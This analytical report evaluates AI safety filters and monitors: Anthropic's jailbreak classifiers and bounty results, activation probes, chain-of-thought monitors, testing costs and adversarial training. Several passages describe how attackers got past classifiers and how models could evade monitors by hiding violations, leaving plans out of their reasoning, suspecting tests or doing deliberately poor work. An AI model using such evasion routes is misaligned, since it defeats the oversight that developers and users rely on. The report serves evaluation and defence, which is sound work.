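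The 0.38-point increase corresponds to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's announcement describes the increase as not statistically significant, using error bars calculated separately for each system. That may understate the evidence for a real increase. If both systems processed the same conversations, the classifiers could only add refusals, so they would have caused most of the 19, apart from random variation in Claude's own refusals. The 95% interval for the increase would then be about 0.23 to 0.59 points.

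The number of subjects covered has a larger effect on refusals. When the researchers applied the same improved methods to the rules for all four kinds of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. It let through fewer attacks than the prototype did on prompts from the earlier red teaming, but the red teamers had written those prompts to attack the prototype.

### The public challenge

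From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counts 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count appears to leave out anyone who tried that level and failed.

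Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The borderline jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions and, for the last one, parts of the answer. The other two people got detailed answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

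Participants in the challenge spent about 3,700 hours for the one universal jailbreak found, or 925 hours for each person who passed every level. Testers had found no universal jailbreak for the prototype in an estimated 4,720 hours. That difference could easily be chance, so these results can't show whether reducing refusals made the successor less robust.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses those users found. But participants had only a week, and Anthropic didn't announce prizes until the third day.

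The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most affected participants ran the grader again, and the company regraded the work of the two people who had passed level seven but not level eight.

### Faults that accuracy figures missed

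One report on the prototype at first seemed to answer all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues investigated and found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but the system kept showing the answer briefly afterwards. An accuracy test that recorded only the classifier's verdict would have counted this as a success for the classifier.

Later attacks exposed a weakness in the design. One classifier read the question and the other read the answer, so an attacker could make each look harmless by itself even though the two together were harmful. Making either classifier more accurate on the text it read would not have fixed this, because neither read both. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers also found universal jailbreaks tailored to the company's defences, and that Anthropic used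 them to improve those defences.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. They didn't need a special training method, because their existing input classifier worked well when they also gave it the answer. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions, and the exchange classifier more than halved the number of these per thousand red-teaming queries. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading both sides, because a larger model was now also judging the answers. The larger model made the filter 50% more expensive to run.

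### Two stages and a probe

Cunningham and colleagues reduced computation by building a cascade, in which a lighter classifier selects the exchanges that a more computationally intensive one checks. A false alarm from the first classifier uses some extra computation but doesn't by itself block anyone, so the operator can set that classifier to be very cautious. This system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Updated models and a more efficient pipeline reduced computation about threefold, so the extra stage itself reduced it less than twofold.

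The final system replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe. As Claude writes, it computes a long list of internal numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for harm. Claude computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

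When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls in the separate classifier and combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

For example, if the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65, so the probe can still lead to a refusal when the classifier's score weighs against it. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and the combination let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights using the same exchanges, which would usually exaggerate the benefit, but equal weights did almost as well.

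The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of four systems. The computation column sets the oldest system at 100.

| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
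| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the fall in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with the 23.7% reported for the 2025 successor. A filter that needs so little computation can run on all of a company's traffic, which may matter as much for safety as a modest gain in robustness.

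### Which refusal rate to compare with

Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate is 0.05%, which is 87% lower than the 0.38% it reports for the original classifiers. In the table, the rate for the separate input and output classifiers is 0.073%, which would make the reduction about 32%.

The two older figures describe different systems. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over Claude without classifiers for the 2025 successor, which covered only chemical weapons. The 0.073% is the share of live traffic that a later pair of classifiers refused in their first week of use. Cunningham and colleagues built these classifiers to the same general design, but they covered all four kinds of weapons and guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers had set the pair's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a much stricter limit on false positives than the 2025 system's.

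The 0.073% figure is the better comparison for judging the new design, because the same paper reports a vulnerability rate for that system. Comparing with 0.38% shows how much the company's published refusal rates have fallen since early 2025, but it understates the progress, since the 2025 methods refused 1.74% of traffic when they covered all four kinds of weapons.

The table also shows that the final system refused more ordinary traffic than the two systems before it, about 39% more than the two-stage cascade. Part of the difference could come from the measurement periods, since the 0.05% figure is from a month of shadow deployment and the others are from the first week of real use.

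### Is the final system harder to break?

The red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the oldest of the four systems, and one in 198,000 queries against the newest. Those figures give a rate 73% lower for the newest system, but they rest on a single find. If the newest system were exactly as easy to break as the oldest, the expected number of finds would be

$$198{,}000 \times \frac{13}{695{,}000} \approx 3.7.$$

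If the expected number of finds is 3.7 and finds are independent, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-3.7}$, or about 2.5%, and the chance of seeing exactly one is about 9%. The chance of seeing one or none is therefore about 12%. The table applies the same calculation to all three newer systems.

| System | Queries | Finds expected at the oldest system's rate | Actual finds | Chance of that many or fewer |
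|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 4.2 | 2 | 21% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 10.6 | 5 | 5% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 3.7 | 1 | 12% |

These percentages are slightly too low because they treat the oldest system's rate as exact, when it is an estimate from 13 finds. Accounting for that uncertainty raises the final system's figure to about 15%. One find in 198,000 queries gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0001 to 0.028 finds per thousand queries, and the oldest system's rate of 0.0187 is well inside that range.

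The evidence that the newer designs are an improvement is somewhat better when the three are taken together. They had 8 finds in 993,000 queries in total. If all four systems were equally easy to break, the newer three would do at least this well about 4.5% of the time. This figure may overstate the evidence, because finds are not fully independent. A red-teamer who discovers one good trick may report several versions of it.

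The test conditions also changed. Half of the questions used to test the two cascades were new, and the larger prizes and practice rubrics in those rounds should have made people more likely to find jailbreaks. But Cunningham and colleagues also cut the rewards for jailbreaks that worked on fewer questions, which could have discouraged people from reporting the partial successes that the vulnerability rate counts.

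Participants also no longer had to spend credits on queries. The rate is finds divided by queries, so it falls if people send more queries for each idea, even when the classifier is no better. The 198,000 attempts on the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour, so many of them must have been automated or very quick. The researchers also left out queries from anyone whom the classifiers refused less than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the free access for something else. This rule could also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifier.

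Finally, the systems guarded different Claude models: Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest, Opus 4 for the next two and Sonnet 4.5 for the newest. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 affected their comparison much, because the 2025 tests had shown that the classifiers provide most of the protection. This is reasonable, since the classifiers cut successful attacks from 14% to 0.5% in those tests. But a small contribution from the model could still matter, because there was only one find against the newest system.

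The statistical evidence of improvement is strongest for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it. A low count of bounty finds is therefore weak evidence of what a better equipped team could do. Other researchers reviewed the work before it appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but nobody outside Anthropic has published a replication of the four-system comparison.

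### Later tests and the Fable 5 shutdown

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. However, the AI Security Institute has since reported that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues also tested, succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. The institute believes it is the first automated attack to do so.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a related set of classifiers for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests by several groups, using tasks that earlier Claude models could usually complete when nothing blocked them. Some groups attacked Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with very similar safeguards, instead of Fable 5.

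| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
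| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Completed one serious task, but found no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks |

The institute's experts seem to have achieved more in a few hours than the public did in about 1,000, but the two groups had different goals and tools. The institute first succeeded in getting answers to single questions, whereas bounty participants had to get the model to carry out complete tasks. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The institute calls its results interim and warns against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other systems.

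The automated attacker allows a more controlled comparison because Anthropic ran it against several models. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with their usual safeguards, compared with 5% on Fable 5. The added robustness again made the service worse for ordinary users. Anthropic says it prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could launch sooner. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" moved a user to a weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer a day or two later.

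Fable 5 went offline within days of its launch. Quartz (2026) reports that before the launch, the US government, the AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic described the jailbreak that prompted the government's response as potentially narrow and non-universal. Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak could therefore be correct without addressing the government's concern. Willison had made a similar objection to the prototype test in 2025.

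After restoring access, Anthropic proposed grading cybersecurity jailbreaks on a five-level scale from informational to critical. The grade depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but it would score zero today because ordinary security scanners already detect the flaw. Evaluators may also raise the grade of a narrow jailbreak if its output is dangerous enough.

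In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the next version. Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5. The claim about critical jailbreaks does not rule out that testers found some at the level below, which the scale calls high. To compare Fable 5.1 with its predecessors, an outside evaluator would need to know how many jailbreaks testers found at each level and how much effort they put into finding them.

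## Testing monitors that read activations or reasoning

Anthropic's newest jailbreak filter combines a separate classifier with a probe that reads Claude's internal activations. Other developers also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Activations and written reasoning both come from the monitored model's own processing, so an evaluator has to find out how an attacker could change them and whether the model could too.

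### How the two monitors work

A simple probe, like the one in Anthropic's filter, takes a weighted sum of the model's activations at each token. To score a whole text, it can average those sums. Write $x_j$ for the activations at token $j$ of a text with $n$ tokens, $w$ for the learned weights and $b$ for an offset. The probe computes

$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\Big),$$

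where $w \cdot x_j$ is the weighted sum for one token and $\sigma$ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The probe flags the text if $s$ is above a threshold. To train it, the developer runs labelled examples through the language model and fits $w$ and $b$ to the activations.

A reasoning monitor is a language model that reads another model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. The operator gives the monitor a question, such as whether the other model cheated on a task. The monitor needs instructions but no training data. It takes more compute to run than a probe, but it may find a motive that the other model's actions don't show. For example, a model that fails a test on purpose can behave exactly like one that lacks the skill.

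Both monitors can do very well on ordinary data, because harmful requests tend to produce similar activations and a model with no reason to hide a plan often writes it down. These patterns may not hold under attack. An attacker can search for a wording that keeps the request harmful but moves the activations across the monitor's threshold, and a model can leave its plan out of its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) names human attackers and misaligned agents (AI systems with aims their developers did not intend) as adversaries who might try to evade monitoring.

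### A probe for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations, such as requests for medical advice, that could lead to significant harm. The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4o generated the training examples, and the test conversations came from six other collections, including medical notes and red-teaming prompts.

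The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models doing the same job, and used roughly a millionth of the computation. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes suit the first stage of a cascade.

Even the AUROC may overstate how well the probe would perform on real traffic, because the test set leaves out conversations that are probably the hardest to classify. GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and the researchers dropped those it rated ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. They also wrote roughly 100 difficult cases by hand. In one, a user asks whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit doors. The probe classed this as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

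One of the researchers later helped attack a probe of the same design. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, had language models try to write conversations that the probe would misclassify. After each batch, the attacking model was told which attempts had worked and, briefly, why. It had no access to the probe's internals. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in the first batch, before any feedback, and in the second half of the batches.

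| Attacking model | Missed high-stakes, first batch | Missed high-stakes, second half | False alarms, first batch | False alarms, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% | 20.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 22.5% | 0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 7.3% |

An evaluator who used only GPT-OSS-120B would have concluded that the probe was robust, and one who stopped GPT-5 after its first batch would have estimated the miss rate at 8%.

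The 63.6% is still hard to interpret because another version of GPT-5 judged which conversations were really high-stakes, and the attackers wrote new conversations instead of altering existing ones. They could therefore succeed by finding subjects where the judge and the probe differed on what counts as "high-stakes", including the ambiguous cases that McKenzie and colleagues had excluded. Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some of the judge's labels, such as "high-stakes" for a user who had trouble updating the mailing address on an investment account. Other errors were clearly the probe's, such as flagging a user's question about buying a 99-cent set of digital brushes with a sternly worded licence.

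### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes separately on unfamiliar data and on inputs made to defeat them, and their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Most training prompts were short, while the long test prompts surrounded a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

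The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as an ordinary classifier. The first four numeric columns show the share of harmful prompts each one missed.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Published jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
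| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Averaging explains the failure on long prompts. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any text with a mean above zero. In a text of 100 tokens, the mean is 0.2, and the probe flags it. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the mean is about −0.99, and the probe misses the request. An attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but it still averages over the whole text.

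A probe can use the highest token score instead, but then every extra token in a harmless prompt is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a prompt of a million tokens has a 63% chance of a false alarm, assuming the tokens are independent. One such probe missed 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe averages token scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It did nearly as well on long prompts as the probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train.

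The new design handled unfamiliar data much better than the ordinary attention probe, cutting missed long attacks from 87.9% to 3.0%. It barely helped with rewritten attacks, where the share missed fell only from 43.4% to 42.5%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The rewritten attacks are closer to a static set, although the researchers call them "adaptive red teaming". Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once to make its purpose less obvious, with no feedback from the probe. A search that used feedback from the selected probe would probably succeed more than 42.5% of the time. The researchers had first built an attack that used feedback and found it not significantly better than a single rewrite. But feedback made a large difference to GPT-5 in Blandfort and Graham's test, so the Gemini result may mean that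 the search was weak.

The study's summary score, a 2.64% error for the selected probe, shows none of this. It is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense for choosing a threshold because attacks are rare, but the 42.5% should appear beside the score.

### Failures that more training data can fix

To tell the two kinds of failure apart, developers can add varied training data and test the probe again on inputs it has not seen. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) did this with probes meant to detect deceptive answers from Google's Gemma 3 models. On clean data, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. When the models answered in unusual styles, such as a pirate's or Shakespeare's, the probe on the largest model did no better than chance. After Kumar added four of the eight styles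 to the training data, the mean AUROC on the other four was 0.983. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, and the original failure came from narrow training data.

Kumar's results also suggest that the probes may detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. A prompt told the models to answer deceptively, but 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct, and the probes scored these just as highly as real lies. A probe trained on these examples also failed on another kind of deception, in which the model's answer contradicts its own belief. Its AUROC on the largest model was 0.147, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Adding more writing styles would not necessarily fix this failure.

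A monitor can do well on one set of attack inputs and poorly on another. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that read a model's activations while it answers. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack of two fixed kinds. When the researchers made 21 versions of an attack and kept the one with the lowest probe score, the probe caught 65%. In another test, the same probe stopped every attack but also every harmless answer.

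### Are probes harder to attack than text classifiers?

In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* reported that probes resisted adversarial pressure better than text classifiers, whatever level of access the attacker had. This was a reasonable hope, because disguising the words of a request may leave its meaning, and so perhaps the activations, much the same.

Later tests don't support it as a general rule. Kumar cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which text added to a prompt reduced a probe's recall to near zero. In the Gemini study, which monitor did better depended on the attack. The selected probe missed 2.4% of the published jailbreaks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%, but the probe missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks as Flash did. Part of that second difference arises because Flash flags more inputs overall. It flagged 14.1% of short harmless security questions, while the probe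 flagged 6.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 6.7%, so it is the fairer comparison. It missed 146 of the 431 rewritten attacks, and the probe missed 183.

The 2024 paper's claim that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes has held up better. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding even a weaker language model to a probe could improve the result, and Anthropic's filter benefits in the same way. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest estimated error by sending about 8% of prompts from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error were wide.

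### Evaluating reasoning monitors

Most evaluations of reasoning monitors begin with models that are not trying to hide anything. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly. The researchers describe their method as a complement to adversarial tests.

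OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger set of evaluations for the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra carries out a task, a monitor answers a question about what it did, and OpenAI compares the answer with the truth. There are three kinds of question:

- OpenAI changes something in the task, such as adding a hint, and asks whether the change influenced Astra's answer.
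- Astra solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- Astra's output has a property that OpenAI can check, such as cheating on a coding test, and the monitor has to predict it.

OpenAI runs each evaluation with a monitor that sees only the reasoning, one that sees only actions and outputs, and one that sees everything. It scores them with a measure called g-mean², which in its basic form is

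$$\text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

The score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10% of good behaviour scores 0.81, the same as one that catches 81% with no false alarms. On ten million harmless tasks, the monitor with the 10% false alarm rate would raise a million false alarms.

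Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and they generally did better still when the reasoning was longer. Astra was harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it wrote less. In several evaluations, the difference nearly disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length. Astra can also do more than Sol without written reasoning. The AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes this way, while Sol could solve half only of those that take a person under 4 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

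Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra than on Sol, but some of that gain was not real progress. In one evaluation, both models hid a violation, and monitors scored higher on Astra only because it hid the violation less skilfully. Some results also rest on very few cases. OpenAI reports a result for the third kind of question if there are at least three instances of the behaviour. A monitor that caught all three could still have a true miss rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

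A less monitorable model also complicates other safety measurements. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and ran its misalignment monitor on the results. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have missed more. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor's catch rate on Astra was less than half its rate on Sol. A gap that large seems unlikely for actions as visible as deleting a user's data, but a smaller one could account for part of the difference in flags.

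### When the model tries to evade the monitor

As an early warning of monitor evasion, OpenAI measures how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lowercase. With reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. The AI Security Institute also found an increase, from 48% to 93%, on its own version of the test. Writing in lowercase isn't evasion, and the institute did not directly test whether Astra can evade a monitor.

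According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. This conclusion is based largely on adversarial evaluations in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors.

Ordinary results don't establish how often a monitor would catch misbehaviour if the model left out the evidence. If a monitor catches 95% of spontaneous misbehaviour, that may be because the model mentions what it is doing 95% of the time. The figure then reflects the model's habits as much as the monitor's accuracy, and the catch rate without that evidence could be 90% or zero.

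A monitor's average catch rate over real incidents can hide a failure to catch deliberate evasion. If 1% of incidents involve deliberate evasion and the monitor catches none of them, its overall catch rate falls only from 95% to about 94%. An evaluator therefore needs a separate test in which the model has instructions or an incentive to evade the monitor. As with any attack, a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the monitor is robust.

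A successful evasion in the test shows that the model can evade, but not that it would choose to. OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. This evidence is weaker when a model suspects it is being tested, and Astra's reasoning showed that suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, OpenAI could only exclude tasks where a model wrote its suspicion down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol does.

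### Monitoring as one layer

OpenAI argues that a monitor can be worth running even if it doesn't catch everything. It relies mainly on training Astra to behave well and uses monitoring as an additional layer, which it has extended to all use of Astra with tools. Most of the misbehaviour it describes comes from carelessness or overeagerness to finish a task. A model that doesn't conceal its misbehaviour leaves plenty of evidence for a monitor to find, and developers can use the findings to improve the next model.

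This is a good argument for keeping the monitor, but its strength depends on which incidents do the most damage. If a monitor stops 90% of 990 careless incidents and 10% of 10 deliberate ones, it stops 892 of the 1,000 incidents. But if each deliberate incident does as much damage as a thousand careless ones, the monitor prevents only about 17% of the damage.

Nobody knows the real proportions, and the monitor's own records are a poor guide to them. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and so far only false alarms and artificial tests have triggered it. The records would look the same whether no such plans existed or the monitor had missed them.

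Monitors that read different evidence can catch some of what the others miss. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious from the actions alone, even if the reasoning were empty. Deliberately poor work is much harder to recognise from actions alone. For such cases, OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including activation monitors, which would also need adaptive tests.

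## Paying for the tests and acting on their results

Few evaluators can run every test a classifier or monitor needs. Adversarial tests require expert hours, prize money, computation and human grading, and testers need enough days of access to the system. The evaluator must decide how much to spend on each kind of test, and the operator must then decide what to do about the failures.

### What static and adaptive tests cost

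*AutoRISE* (2026) describes an automated search in which an AI agent keeps revising its attack strategies. Two runs cost $115.85 in API charges and took about 15.4 hours. Grading accounted for 54–72% of the spending, because three language models scored every sample. Running the finished set of attacks on another model cost $1 to $3.

A static test can still cost more than an adaptive one, because the price depends mostly on how many answers the test has to generate and grade. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model, and their average spending per find implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the price down by screening. The first screening stage took 240,000 queries, whereas trying all 1,500 random and expert-guided combinations on all 360 requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million.

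| Test | Kind | Published cost | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoRISE*, finished set on one more model | Static | $1–3 | Finding the attacks |
| Timm and colleagues, 1,000 random combinations on one model | Static | About $3,700–5,000 | Building the tools, human labelling |
| *AutoRISE*, two searches | Adaptive, automated | $116 | Researchers' time |
| Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | Adaptive, human | $55,000 in prizes | Unpaid hours, computation, staff |

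The $116 figure does not apply to heavily defended systems, which people may spend thousands of hours trying to break. Prize money also greatly understates the cost of that work. Anthropic's challenge paid about $15 for each hour participants spent, far less than a skilled tester would charge.

Human grading and review add to the cost of testing. Timm and colleagues' own red-teamers made 720 judgments to check the automated grader. At five minutes each, those judgments would take 60 hours. Two outside experts also reviewed each of the 180 most technical requests before testing began.

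### Days instead of weeks

Money can't make up for a short testing period. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model that limits how many queries they can send. If three teams equally split a limit of 30 queries a minute, each can send 14,400 a day. The first screening stage in Timm and colleagues' study used 60,000 queries per model, which would take each team more than four days.

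A short test can also miss what a slightly longer one would find. Anthropic's 2025 challenge would have done so if it had ended after five days.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to keep good relations with them. This gives testers a reason not to demand more time or publish embarrassing results. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but many questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

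Some testers have better access. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, five major developers have agreed to let a US government centre test models before release. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, so that testers can measure how much the safeguards contribute. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The blogger welcomes the programme but says it falls short of OpenAI's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

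That programme initially covers models in training and internal use, so it doesn't give more time to people testing a misuse filter before launch. A guaranteed minimum testing period could give them that time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers wait at least 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90, before using a new version of a model internally for anything except safety testing. Developers could also apply the same rule before public release.

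### Dividing a fixed budget

Measuring a classifier on ordinary data is the easiest part to budget for, because the precision of the result is predictable. If the classifier flags 0.05% of traffic, a million exchanges produce about 500 flags, which a person can read in about 17 hours at two minutes each. Reading the flags from a second million would take another 17 hours and narrow the margin of error by only 29%.

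Static tests need only enough money for one run after each planned update, because repeating the same attacks on an unchanged system reveals little except random variation. The rest of the budget can go to adaptive search. There is no formula for how much is enough, because nobody knows in advance how much another hour of searching will find.

The table divides a hypothetical budget of $100,000 for a new filter. The assumed rates are $150 an hour for expert attackers and $2 for each item a person reads.

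| Part of the test | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Reading 500 flags, checking 4,000 harmless near-misses, computation | $10,000 |
| Static tests | One run after each of ten updates | $5,000 |
| Expert attackers | 300 hours | $45,000 |
| Automated search | Queries and automated grading | $10,000 |
| Human grading | Checking 2,500 of the grader's decisions | $5,000 |
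| Reserve | Another adaptive round after launch | $25,000 |

An operator who has only changed a threshold could spend much less on experts and more on testing harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones. An operator who expects no skilled attackers might skip the reserve.

Cheap tests can also show experts where to start. On the two models that Timm and colleagues broke, random combinations succeeded most in nearly the same subjects as the expert's did (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairs of model and subject). Random combinations can't guide experts on a system that resists all of them, which is the kind that most needs expert attention.

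AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a free tool that keeps running an evaluation where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. The tool suits measurements on ordinary data and static sets. An evaluator should be careful about using such a rule to end an adaptive search, because a search stuck on a bad idea also gives a stable result of zero.

### Retraining on the failures

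Developers often respond to a successful attack by training the classifier on it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), using a classifier meant to reject any story continuation in which a character gets injured. Contractors wrote continuations with injuries that the classifier missed, some of them using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers trained new versions on these attacks and on automatic paraphrases of them, then had contractors attack again.

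| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

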